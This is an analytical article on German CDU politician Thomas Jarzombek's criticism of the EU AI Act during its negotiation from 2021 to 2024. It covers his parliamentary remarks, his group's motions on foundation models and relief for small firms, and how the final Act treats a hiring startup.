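# Thomas Jarzombek's criticism of the EU AI Act during its negotiation, 2021 to 2024

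## Thomas Jarzombek and the negotiation of the AI Act

Thomas Jarzombek is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) who has represented a Düsseldorf constituency in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2009. The AI Act (in German, KI-Verordnung) is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. For most of that period, Jarzombek's party was in opposition, and a coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) negotiated for Germany in Brussels. He spoke on the Act in the Bundestag on 13 October 2023, after the final talks had begun. The opposition and the coalition argued about what the Act would cost small companies, whether it should regulate large AI models directly, and how well the government had negotiated.

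### His offices

According to his Bundestag biography, which is based on information members supply themselves, Jarzombek began an economics degree in Düsseldorf in 1993 and founded an IT consulting company there in 1996. He was its managing partner until 2013 and remained a partner until the end of 2017. He also served on the Düsseldorf city council from 1999 to 2005 and in the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia from 2005 to 2009.

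Jarzombek rejects the label of former startup founder. In *Start-up-Spirit für Luft- und Raumfahrt*, an interview with the Berlin science park operator WISTA after the change of government in 2021, he said that his firm grew out of freelance work as a system administrator, ended up with five people and was funded from cash flow. In 2000 he joined a startup project for shopping by mobile phone, but the team gave it up for lack of funding. In the interview, he also distinguished startups from the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized businesses. He said that startups use venture capital to become large international companies quickly, and that policy has to approach the Mittelstand differently. The AI Act does not make this distinction and gives its reliefs to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) "including start-ups".

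According to the biography, Jarzombek was the government's aerospace coordinator from 2017 to 2021 and the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and startups from 2018 to 2021. Both starting years are probably too early. A curriculum vitae from his time in office, AHK Griechenland's *Thomas Jarzombek*, dates the aerospace post to 11 April 2018 and the startup post to 31 July 2019. The local news site Ddorf-Aktuell, in *Thomas Jarzombek wird Beauftragter für Digitale Wirtschaft und Start-ups*, reported that economics minister Peter Altmaier appointed him to the startup post on a 31 July. On these dates, he held that post for a little over two years.

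The federal government described the commissioner's job in a written answer to parliament in September 2019, *Stärkung der Bereiche Mittelstand und Digitales im Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie* (Bundesregierung, 2019). The commissioner was to keep up contact with digital companies and startups, see a blockchain strategy through, and press for better conditions in financing, regulation and public purchasing. A separate unit of the ministry handled AI policy and also followed AI work at European level. The post gives Jarzombek some authority on what startups need, but it is not evidence that he shaped Germany's first response to the AI Act.

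He was, however, in office when that response began. When the Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, the CDU led the federal government under Angela Merkel and held the economics ministry, where Jarzombek was commissioner. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also belongs to the CDU, and the explanatory text of the proposal, the European Commission's *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), traces the project to a commitment in her political guidelines. The coalition that Jarzombek's group later criticised took office in December 2021, more than seven months into the procedure and after the talks had begun.

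In opposition, Jarzombek became the CDU/CSU group's spokesman on education and research and joined the Bundestag's digital committee. The group is the joint parliamentary group of the two Christian democratic parties. He was not its spokesman on digital policy, but he had a party role closer to the subject. According to the curriculum vitae published by his present ministry, BMDS's *Thomas Jarzombek*, he joined the national executive of the Mittelstands- und Wirtschaftsunion, the Christian democrats' association for small and medium-sized business, in 2021 and headed its commission on digital affairs.

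Jarzombek has been parliamentary state secretary in the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation since 6 May 2025. According to the ministry, parliamentary state secretaries can represent the minister in parliament and at meetings of the government, so he made his 2026 statements about the Act as a member of the executive.

### What the Act asks of a small company

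The Act sorts AI systems by their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace, according to the law firm CMS. High-risk systems may go on sale only if they meet a long list of requirements. For some other systems, such as chatbots and "deepfakes", the Commission proposed only minimal transparency duties, so that people know what they are dealing with. Most remaining software carries no special duties.

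A startup might sell hiring software that scores job applicants and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Under Article 6(2) of the final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, and point 4(a) of that annex covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. If the program counts as AI, neither the size of the seller nor the sophistication of the technology affects this classification.

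A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people. *Employment*, a European Commission guidance page with worked examples, classifies ranking CVs and scoring applicants' answers as high-risk. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt, and one that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording falls outside the category altogether. A provider who relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system. The negotiators added the exemption to the Commission's 2021 proposal, so criticism from before the final deal may refer to a text without it.

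The startup's ranking tool stays high-risk, and the startup, as its "provider", carries most of the work. In the final text the European Parliament and Council require it to

- run a risk management process over the whole life of the product, with testing before release (Article 9);
- examine its training and test data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination (Article 10);
- write technical documentation before the first sale and keep it for ten years (Articles 11 and 18);
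- build in automatic logging, clear instructions for the customer and a way for a human to override the result (Articles 12 to 14);
- reach a suitable level of accuracy and security (Article 15);
- operate a documented quality management system (Article 17).

The startup must then assess for itself whether the system complies, sign a declaration that it does, attach the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) and register the system in an EU database. If the system later turns out to break the rules, the startup must correct or withdraw it.

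Under the AI Act, small firms may submit the technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up, and their quality management system need only be proportionate to their size. All providers of hiring software may check their own compliance under Article 43(2), without an outside testing body. Makers of AI for medical devices often need an external assessment because existing product rules already require one.

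The employer that buys the software also has duties, but fewer. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. If it resells the software under its own name or changes it substantially, it takes over the provider's duties.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the European leasing federation Leaseurope, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems such as hiring software. The startup in the example has therefore not yet had a year of compliance that would show the real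 cost.

### From proposal to law

Only the Commission can propose a regulation of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each work out a position and then have to agree on one text. They usually do so in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that also includes the Commission.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
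| 8 December 2021 | SPD, Greens and FDP take office in Berlin; CDU/CSU goes into opposition |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position; the trilogue begins |
| 13 October 2023 | Bundestag debate in which Jarzombek speaks |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement in the trilogue |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament adopts the agreed text |
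| 21 May 2024 | Council adopts it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The last votes left little room for changes. Once Parliament had voted in March 2024, the Council could approve Parliament's wording as it stood. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the Council of the EU's note on the result of that vote, records the expectation that it would do so. A critic who wanted different rules therefore had to win the argument by December 2023. The Bundestag debate of October 2023 took place about eight weeks before then, when little time remained but changes were still possible.

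### Why ChatGPT changed the talks

ChatGPT appeared six days before the Council settled its position. It drew public attention to foundation models, which fitted badly into the Commission's scheme. These are large models, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. The same language model can draft a letter, summarise a contract or sort job applications. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in August 2021, four months after the Commission's proposal.

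The proposal tied the heavy duties to a system's intended purpose, but a foundation model has no single purpose. If the hiring startup builds its software on a large developer's language model, the startup is the provider of a high-risk system and has to look for bias and document how the system was developed. Much of the information it needs, such as what text the model was trained on, is known only to the developer. Because the developer has not put any hiring software on the market, it would have owed the startup very little under the 2021 approach.

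Negotiators could respond by putting duties on the model itself, or by leaving them with the companies that turn models into products. The choice is awkward for advocates of small firms, because rules for the model relieve the many startups that build on it but burden the few European companies trying to train one. Parliament's position of June 2023 contained separate duties for foundation models. The final Act also has them, under the name "general-purpose AI models", and Article 25(4) requires suppliers of such models to set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider of a high-risk system receives.

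Jarzombek was also interested in the use of these models in education. In *Die Chancen in den Blick nehmen, europäisch denken und Prüfungsformate anpassen*, a signed comment published by bag arbeit, an association of employment and training enterprises, he wrote that language models had mattered in the debate since late 2022 at the latest. He wanted schools to buy licences from European providers instead of subsidising American corporations worth trillions. The comment does not discuss the AI Act, but it shows that he cared about how European model makers fared as well as how their products were used.

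### What a government can do in Brussels, and an opposition in Berlin

Germany is one of 27 member states in the Council. Civil servants from the member states go through a proposal article by article in a working group, ambassadors take up what remains open, and ministers formally decide. The German economics ministry, under a Green minister, and the justice ministry, under an FDP minister, shared the lead on the AI Act. The ministries have to agree on a position before German officials can defend it, and Germany abstains when they cannot agree.

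The Council adopts laws like the AI Act by a qualified majority of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A state that abstains adds to neither figure, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Germany has close to a fifth of the population, which makes it the most valuable single partner in any majority, but a blocking minority needs at least four states. In the trilogue, the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for all the others, and in the second half of 2023 that was Spain. The German government could influence Spain's negotiating mandate and threaten to withhold its vote at the end, but it could not dictate the outcome. A complaint about its conduct has to name something that lay within these powers.

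The opposition had even weaker means of influencing the negotiation. Article 23 of the German constitution obliges the government to inform the Bundestag about EU matters early and fully, and to take the Bundestag's opinion into account when it negotiates. But the Bundestag needs a majority to adopt an opinion, and the coalition had one. The CDU/CSU group could table a motion (Antrag) calling on the government to take a certain line in Brussels and force the coalition parties to vote on it in public, but the motion bound nobody if they voted it down. Such motions are good evidence of what the group wanted and when.

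Parliamentary groups can also submit written questions, which the government has to answer. The government described Jarzombek's startup post in one such answer, after the AfD, then in opposition, asked what the new commissioner was for. It replied with a list of tasks. Such questions can reveal a government's position while talks are still running. Members can also press ministers in committee and speak in plenary debates, as Jarzombek did.

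The CDU and CSU could also influence the Act through the European Parliament. Their members there belonged to its largest group, the European People's Party, and took part in drafting and voting on Parliament's position. Jarzombek's political allies therefore helped to write the Act throughout their time in opposition in Germany.

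## What Jarzombek said in parliament and the press

Jarzombek's known statements on AI policy during the negotiation come from the plenary debate of 13 October 2023, a session of the research committee on 29 November 2023 and an expert hearing of the same committee on 15 May 2024. There is no known press interview from 2021 to 2024 in which he discusses the AI Act, though a regional paper or a trade magazine may have printed one. His view of the Commission's proposal in 2021, when he still held office, is unknown.

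### The speech of 13 October 2023

The Bundestag had set aside 68 minutes for two motions, one from the CDU/CSU group on the AI Act and one from the AfD on the trilogue. According to the stenographic record, Jarzombek spoke twelfth and did not mention the Act by name. He was the third speaker for his group, after Ronja Kemmer, who introduced its motion, and Nadine Schön.

Jarzombek called the debate "crazy". He said the plenary had discussed AI three times that year, each time on an opposition motion, once from the Left and twice from his own group. "So much for your interest," he added. He said he was still looking for the person in government who was really keen on the subject, and complained that only "dystopians" came to the microphone. His count is weak evidence that the government lacked interest, because a governing majority can act through its ministries and does not need motions.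 Schön had already made the point better when she said that the coalition parties had adopted no position on the Act and that parliament was therefore giving the government no guidance for the talks.

Jarzombek addressed much of what followed to Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the digital committee. She had said that a billion ChatGPT queries in a month used as much energy as the city of Oldenburg in a year. Jarzombek asked whether she wanted to switch off ChatGPT or Oldenburg, and proposed restarting Germany's last three nuclear plants to power the data centres. The joke had some bearing on the Act, because the European Parliament's text contained provisions on the resources AI consumes and the CDU/CSU motion called for removing them.

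His one argument about regulation was a comparison with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. He recalled that people in the GDPR debate had always said that if Europe was best at regulating, it would also get the global champions. Years later, he said, he could see no European champions in cloud computing or data infrastructure. He said Europe must not repeat the mistake by becoming "world champion in regulating" and forgetting to look at AI from the market side as well. Armand Zorn of the SPD called out, "Yes! That's right!"

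Jarzombek's comparison with the GDPR counts against the promise that strict rules will by themselves produce strong companies, which some coalition speakers had come close to making again. It does not show that the GDPR is the reason Europe has no large cloud companies, and Jarzombek gave a different reason a minute later. He said American technology companies are so large because they get "gigantic" contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and then from the Defense Department itself. If he is right, regulation is at most one cause among several. He also made the comparison without mentioning any specific duty, deadline or cost in the Act.

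Jarzombek did not use the word "overregulation" (Überregulierung) in this speech or in his later committee contributions. In the October debate, Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP, which was in government, used it. He argued that overregulation hurts small AI companies most, while large ones handle the paperwork easily, so it protects companies like Microsoft and Google. The AfD's motion also warned of overregulation. Kemmer made the remark about startups and SMEs that have no large legal departments. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a news summary published the same day, attributes it to her and does not mention Jarzombek.

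In this speech, Jarzombek discussed startups' need for computing power and customers, but did not mention the cost of complying with the Act. He said Germany needed data centres "especially for startups, for open-source developers, for the Mittelstand", and mentioned LEAM, a plan for large European AI models promoted by the German AI association, KI-Bundesverband. He said he had found nothing for it in the budget. He then asked the two state secretaries who had spoken where the federal contracts for German AI startups were. He said the state of Baden-Württemberg had placed a large order with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer of language models, whereas the federal government had "completely slept through" the matter.

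Most of these demands probably come from *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2023), a motion on building up AI that the CDU/CSU parliamentary group put forward, dated 19 September. Jarzombek referred to a "whole package of proposals" from the previous sitting week, which fits the motion's date.

The reference to LEAM is also the only passage about foundation models, and it concerns building them. Jarzombek took no position on how to regulate them, although Zorn had complained that the CDU/CSU motion contained not a word on how to deal with generative AI. Zorn overstated this, since the CDU/CSU group wanted to limit documentation duties for foundation models to very large developers. Jarzombek spoke four places after Zorn and did not correct him.

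His criticism of the coalition was mostly about money. He said the government was cutting federal AI funds by more than 20 percent. He also said his group had found out through written questions that the 1.6 billion euros Funke-Kaiser had just cited as investment in AI were "simply invented". Funke-Kaiser shouted back that the CDU/CSU could not do sums. A few minutes earlier, Kemmer had interjected that the 1.6 billion dated from her own party's time in government, which is hard to reconcile with Jarzombek's claim that the figure was invented.

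Jarzombek said nothing in the speech about Germany's conduct in Brussels. Kemmer accused the coalition of being largely absent from the negotiating table and of missing deadlines, and Schön said that members had tried for months to find out who was negotiating what. Jarzombek's closest remark was an interjection about disunity at home. When Zorn promised that the coalition would make more use of data, Jarzombek told him to get the Greens to agree to that and wished him fun.

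### The replies, and how far they reach him

Funke-Kaiser, Barbara Benkstein of the AfD and Rößner all spoke before Jarzombek, so they were answering Kemmer and the motion. Their criticism is still relevant to him because he had served in the government they were talking about.

Funke-Kaiser said that generative AI had caught the CDU/CSU unprepared. In 2018, OpenAI presented its first generative language model, GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That same year, the CDU-led government adopted an AI strategy that did not mention generative AI. In 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and the government updated its strategy, again without mentioning generative AI. Funke-Kaiser called the failure to aim for a German or European model an original error.

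Jarzombek was aerospace coordinator in 2018, so the charge hardly applies to him. The 2020 update came while he was startup commissioner, though another part of the ministry handled AI policy. He used neither fact in his defence. He told Funke-Kaiser that anyone who still spends most of his speaking time on what the CDU/CSU did in 2018 has no attention left for doing something himself. He later added that "we" had deliberately kept the strategy open to all technologies instead of describing every single one.

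That answer is fair for 2018 but weaker for 2020, because the size of GPT-3 was public by then and large models need the kind of data centre that Jarzombek was now demanding. Kemmer also had a fair point when she asked from her seat where the FDP's own motions on generative AI had been.

Benkstein asked why the CDU/CSU had not put its ideas on AI and digitalisation into practice when it had the chance. She also reminded the group that it had long resisted a federal digital ministry, the kind Jarzombek now serves in. Kemmer interjected that the Act was only being negotiated now. This is mostly right as a defence of the group's record on the Act, although the Commission had published its proposal seven months before the CDU-led government left office.

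It does not help Jarzombek much, because his speech was about computing power and public contracts, and a German government could have acted on both without waiting for the EU. His job as startup commissioner had included pressing for better conditions in public purchasing. He could not award contracts himself, but in October 2023 he did not mention what had come of that task.

Rößner argued that common rules give companies legal certainty and a level playing field, that many companies were asking for them, and that calls for deregulation were out of date. Kemmer interjected, "No! The right regulation!" Jarzombek interrupted Rößner repeatedly, twice complaining that her whole speech was "only negative". When she told him that answers were needed on how much data the systems consume, he replied that they would not be found by thinking everything is terrible. In his own speech, he claimed that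 she had spent five minutes listing nothing but risks.

That was inaccurate, because she had opened with AI laboratories, research funding, better conditions for founders and access to data. Only then did she turn to cases such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Jarzombek did not address the argument about legal certainty.

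His colleague Reinhard Brandl then raised the same issue. Brandl said German AI companies did not know whether the Act would cover them or how much work it would bring. He read out a statement from Aleph Alpha saying that the uncertainty was making many firms hold back. Rößner and Brandl could both be right, because a finished law can give companies certainty even if two and a half years of negotiation have left them unsure.

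Only Holger Becker of the SPD answered Jarzombek directly. Jarzombek had ended with the idiom "Ran an den Speck!" (roughly "let's get stuck in"), and Becker assured him that the coalition had long since done so. He said Germany ranked third in the world in AI research. Becker found so much agreement between the motion and the coalition's own policy that he could not see how the CDU/CSU could also claim that Germany was on the sidelines. Jarzombek called out "Exactly!", meaning that it was. On the GDPR, Becker said only that the coalition had learned from it and would work for uniform application of the Act. No one answered the question about federal contracts.

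### The question of 29 November 2023

Nearly seven weeks later the research committee discussed the research ministry's action plan for AI, a list of 50 measures. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023), Jarzombek, his group's rapporteur, said AI was another technology in which Germany had no knowledge, no ability and no players of its own. He said the quarrel at OpenAI over its chief executive Sam Altman showed that Germany should not depend on events in Silicon Valley. He also welcomed 500 million euros of investment in the German company Aleph Alpha and two billion from the Schwarz Group, a retail company, for AI in Heilbronn, and said the government had nothing to do with either.

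Jarzombek called the action plan a "simulation of government work" and "hot air". His own list was similar to the one from October: computing capacity for startups and the Mittelstand, the state as a customer, and AI in education. He added data protection, which he considered a core problem for AI models when exaggerated. This is the closest he came to naming a specific legal burden, and it comes from the GDPR, not the AI Act.

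Anna Christmann of the Greens picked up the phrase about hot air, saying that the previous government had announced five billion euros for AI and spent just over one billion. Her criticism applied to Jarzombek more directly than anything said in the October debate, because he had held office in that government and was now criticising its successor for plans without substance. He did not respond to it when he spoke again.

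In that second turn he raised the Act by name and asked the government where things stood, since the committee had not yet looked at the subject properly. He said Germany wanted to be world champion in research and in creating AI jobs, "and not the world champion in regulation". He described a fierce battle in Brussels with the German government in the middle of it. He mentioned the joint paper by Germany, France and Italy, and asked whether the government expected a decision on 6 December.

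The paper concerned foundation models. Christmann said the position behind it was to regulate applications according to their risk, but not the development of models. She counted it a success that Germany had persuaded France and Italy to support this position. Mario Brandenburg, the FDP state secretary at the research ministry, told Jarzombek that his ministry fully agreed with the paper and considered it unhelpful to regulate the underlying models. He was also sceptical of using a model's size as the test, since a megabyte had once been a lot. He said a practical decision mattered more to him than a quick one. He could not say whether the Act would pass at all, because other ministries were negotiating it. The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December, nine days after the session.

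Jarzombek's question is the only place in the three records where he mentions regulating foundation models, and he gave no opinion on the paper. His slogan suggests he would have liked it. Perhaps he saw little to attack, since a Green and a Free Democrat were both defending light rules for model developers. He also placed the government in the middle of the battle, although Kemmer had described it in October as largely absent. The paper had appeared since then, so he may have been describing a new situation.

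### The hearing of 15 May 2024

The research committee heard experts on the September 2023 motion six days before the Council adopted the Act, which the European Parliament had already adopted. Jarzombek, again his group's rapporteur, regretted the delay in holding the hearing and admitted that he had had to reread the motion, which was nearly eight months old. He speaks three times in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024) and does not mention the AI Act.

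Jarzombek asked instead how startups could get computing time on Germany's public supercomputers and whether the state was acting as an "anchor customer", a first large buyer that gives a young company a base. Jörg Bienert, president of the KI-Bundesverband, largely confirmed Jarzombek's complaint. Bienert said that opening research computers to business was slow and laborious, and that the startups he knew had to use American cloud services. He said his association had written a 260-page LEAM plan for the economics ministry and had then heard that there was no money. He added that he did not see the state acting as a customer for model development at all.

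Other experts were less convinced by the remedy. Boris Hollas, a computer scientist from Dresden, warned that training a large language model would occupy a research supercomputer for weeks, and thought commercial cloud providers served companies better. Nicole Büttner-Thiel, who spoke for the German startup association, knew of no startup that used these machines. She wanted more infrastructure but expected startups to keep using cloud providers too, and did not object to that.

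Several experts criticised the Act when answering other members. Büttner-Thiel did not want to see startups in which five of the first ten employees work in compliance, and Hollas spoke of overregulation. Ingeborg Gräßle, from Jarzombek's own group, had asked where European and German law went too far. After these answers, Jarzombek used his last turn to ask about a language model for schools and the future of the AI research centres. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt brought up the Act unprompted in his reply, saying that the use of AI in schools was highly sensitive and that institutions would have to apply the Act within two years.

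By then the Act's text was settled, and Jarzombek no longer asked about it, although he had called it a neglected subject in November. The hearing was formally about building up AI, speaking time was short, and Gräßle had already covered regulation, but the change since November is still clear. Jarzombek's demands for computing power and public contracts had hardly changed since October, and he was spending more of his time on AI in schools.

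His one known publication from these months is consistent with this. In a comment on language models in education for the association bag arbeit, Jarzombek (2024) called for more research on whether such models help people learn, and for examinations that test how well students use them. He wrote that there was already evidence that older AI-based tutoring systems had a strong effect on learning.

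Jarzombek was also a full member of the digital committee, the lead committee for the CDU/CSU motion on the Act. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) lists him as such for 24 May 2023, as do its *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) for 8 November and its *Protokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) for 15 May 2024, the day of the research committee's hearing. These lists record the committee's membership and do not show whether he spoke or attended.

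## What his parliamentary group demanded for foundation models and smaller firms

Jarzombek proposed no changes to the text of the AI Act in his recorded remarks, but the CDU/CSU group proposed many, most of them in motion 20/7583, *Europäische KI-Verordnung*, of 4 July 2023. Friedrich Merz, then the group's chairman, and Alexander Dobrindt, who headed its CSU members, signed the motion on behalf of the whole group ("und Fraktion"), and Jarzombek's name does not appear. The motion is evidence of his group's position, but it does not show who wrote it or how far he agreed with each point. Ronja Kemmer was the group's rapporteur for the motion in the digital committee.

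### Four texts in twelve months

The group had already tabled a motion on the Act, number 20/3689, also called *Europäische KI-Verordnung*, on 27 September 2022. This was two months before ChatGPT appeared, and the motion contains nothing on foundation models. But the group had noticed the problem these models would cause, and asked for rules to cover companies that sell a high-risk application but buy the technology from a supplier and therefore lack the data they need to comply.

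The group also wanted systems on the Annex III list to count as high-risk only if their actual use was risky, and it backed a proposal to that effect from the Czech Council presidency. The final Act contains an exemption of this kind.

On the same day as motion 20/7583, the CDU/CSU group adopted a position paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft* (2023), which deals with building up AI in Germany and does not discuss the Act. Eleven weeks later, the group turned it into motion 20/8414, with nearly the same demands but a harsher tone. In July, the group had welcomed the government's decision to continue its predecessor's AI programmes. In September, it left that out and criticised the draft budget, which cut spending on AI computing infrastructure from 24 million to 18 million euros.

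Both texts contain Jarzombek's demands in parliament for computing power and for the state to act as an "anchor customer". The group wanted the state to award development contracts by competition before a product was finished. It said the previous government had tried this successfully with rockets and quantum technology. Jarzombek was aerospace coordinator in those years and later became a rapporteur for motion 20/8414, so he may well have contributed the idea.

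In June 2024, the research committee recommended rejecting motion 20/8414. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024), the SPD asked how the group meant to pay for its plans and said that federal AI investment had risen from 85 million euros in 2020 to more than 400 million. The Greens and the FDP found little new in the motion.

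### Article 28b and the group's alternative

Motion 20/7583 was a response to the negotiating position that the European Parliament had adopted three weeks earlier by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Parliament had added an Article 28b on foundation models. In the text published on EUR-Lex, it applies to every provider of such a model, including those who release it under an open-source licence. Before release, the provider had to

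- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- examine the sources of the training data for suitability and bias;
- test the model's performance, safety and cybersecurity;
- limit its energy use and make that use measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions that allow companies using the model to meet their own duties;
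- operate a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The article made no exception for small developers.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, had criticised an earlier draft of the article in *Stellungnahme* (Hacker 2023), his written evidence for a May hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee. He argued that the draft in effect treated every foundation model as high-risk and would make developers assess hypothetical uses that might never occur. He compared this to making every screw to spacecraft standards, when only the screws used in spacecraft should have to meet them. He expected that only companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft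 could afford to comply, an objection he had first made to the Council's version and thought applied to Parliament's too.

The CDU/CSU group wanted to keep Article 28b but narrow it. It wanted a more precise definition of foundation models. The documentation duties would bind only very large developers, whom the law would list according to clear criteria. The group took this idea from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission designates the largest platforms and holds them to stricter duties. The aim was to let companies that buy a model meet their own obligations under the AI Act.

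Developers below the threshold would follow only the rules for systems that are not high-risk, which required little more than telling people they were dealing with AI. The group wanted to remove the copyright duties because it thought they belonged in the EU's copyright directive. It also asked for an early review of the Act so the rules could keep up with the technology.

The motion does not define a "very large" developer by users, revenue, computing power or any other measure, so it is unclear whether Aleph Alpha would have been on the list. It is also unclear what the listed developers would have had to do. The group reserved the "documentation duties" for them and did not ask to remove the duties on risk, data and testing, so the listed developers would presumably have had those too. But the group may have used "documentation duties" loosely to mean the whole article.

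The group justified its scheme by pointing to Europe's weak position. About 73% of foundation models came from the US, it wrote, and 15% from China. That leaves about 12% for the rest of the world, including Europe. In a footnote, the group cited the 2023 feasibility study for LEAM. The German AI association wanted public money for the LEAM plan, so it had an interest in showing a gap. Still, the digital committee had put almost the same figures to its experts in May, and Hacker did not dispute them in his answer.

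These shares are not evidence that the Act was holding Europe back, because none of it applied yet. In committee, the group made the more modest argument that, when so few models come from Europe, it makes more sense to ask how companies could develop more of them there than how best to regulate those few. This is a reasonable argument for sparing small European developers, although it does not address the risks of their models.

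In his evidence, Hacker supported only part of the scheme. He agreed that risk management should depend on the specific use, but he wanted minimum rules for all foundation models, on matters such as transparency, training data and cybersecurity. He suggested giving European SMEs milder implementation rules and financial help with insurance. He also wanted to keep the copyright summary but simplify it, so that a developer who had used 20 million images would not have to check the legal status of each one.

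### Three companies under three texts

The final Act has two levels of duties for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. All providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that providers of open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities unless the model poses a systemic risk.

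Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate other models, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties to notify the Commission, test the models against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

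The table shows how the three texts apply to a large American developer, a smaller European developer, and the startup with the hiring software, which buys its model from one of the two developers.

| Company | Parliament's text, June 2023 | CDU/CSU motion, July 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US developer | All of Article 28b | Documentation and presumably the other duties, but no copyright summary | Basic duties, plus those for systemic risk if the model qualifies |
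| Smaller European developer | All of Article 28b | Only the rules for systems that are not high-risk | Basic duties, with relief for open-source models |
| Startup with hiring software | High-risk duties; every developer must supply documentation | High-risk duties; only listed developers must supply documentation | High-risk duties; developers must generally supply information |

Like the motion, the final Act reserves the heaviest duties for a few providers, whom the Commission can identify and whose number can change with the technology. This does not show that the group influenced the outcome, since others were considering the same approach. The digital committee had already asked its experts in May whether generative AI needed a systemic risk analysis like the one in the DSA. The group also wanted to list developers, whereas the Act classifies models. Under the Act, a small company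 that trained a very large model would have the additional duties, while a large corporation would not have them for a minor model.

The Act is clearly stricter than the motion for the smaller European developer, which has to document its model and comply with the copyright rules that the group wanted to delete. The Act also broadened the required summary to cover training content in general, while Parliament had asked only for a summary of protected works. The Act is still much less demanding for this developer than Article 28b, since the duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to models with systemic risk.

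The hiring startup shows a weakness in the group's scheme. It has the full high-risk duties under all three texts and needs information about the model to fulfil them. Under the motion, a listed American developer would have had to supply documentation, but a smaller European one would not. The startup could still have relied on Article 28(2a) of Parliament's text, which required a written agreement with suppliers about information and technical access, and which the group did not ask to remove. But the American model would have come with documentation by law, which might have made it easier to buy, the opposite of what the group wanted. The European Commission gives the needs of such downstream companies as a main reason for regulating general-purpose models.

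### Relief for startups and SMEs

Only one of the 17 points on the negotiations in motion 20/7583 is specifically about startups and SMEs. In it, the group asked for lighter documentation duties, better access to the bodies that write technical standards, and a multilingual EU online portal for companies doing business in another member state. The 2022 motion was more concrete, demanding reductions in or exemptions from reporting, information and documentation duties. Most of the other relief the group wanted would have helped companies of every size.

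The group wanted a narrower definition of AI, with machine learning at its core. It complained that both the Council's and Parliament's texts still covered logic- and knowledge-based systems, so that conventional software might fall under the Act. Under the narrower definition, a startup whose hiring software ranks applicants by fixed, hand-written rules could have escaped the high-risk duties. That would have helped the company, but a rejected applicant can suffer the same discrimination from fixed rules as from a trained model. The group was not quite consistent on this point, because elsewhere in its motion it praised Parliament for making clear that simple software is outside the Act.

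The group wanted shorter technical documentation for all high-risk systems and risk management rules that were "realistically" workable. It did not say which documents to cut or what compliance would cost.

The group was more specific in its demands against double regulation. It listed nine laws and areas of law whose relationship to the Act was unclear, including the GDPR, the DSA and the rules on medical devices. It wanted regulators to use a sector's existing rules and standards wherever possible. This would help a small maker of medical AI, which would otherwise have to prove similar things twice.

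The group also asked for easier use of data and fewer environmental conditions in regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under an authority's supervision. It was concerned that too many requirements would defeat the purpose of a simplified test environment.

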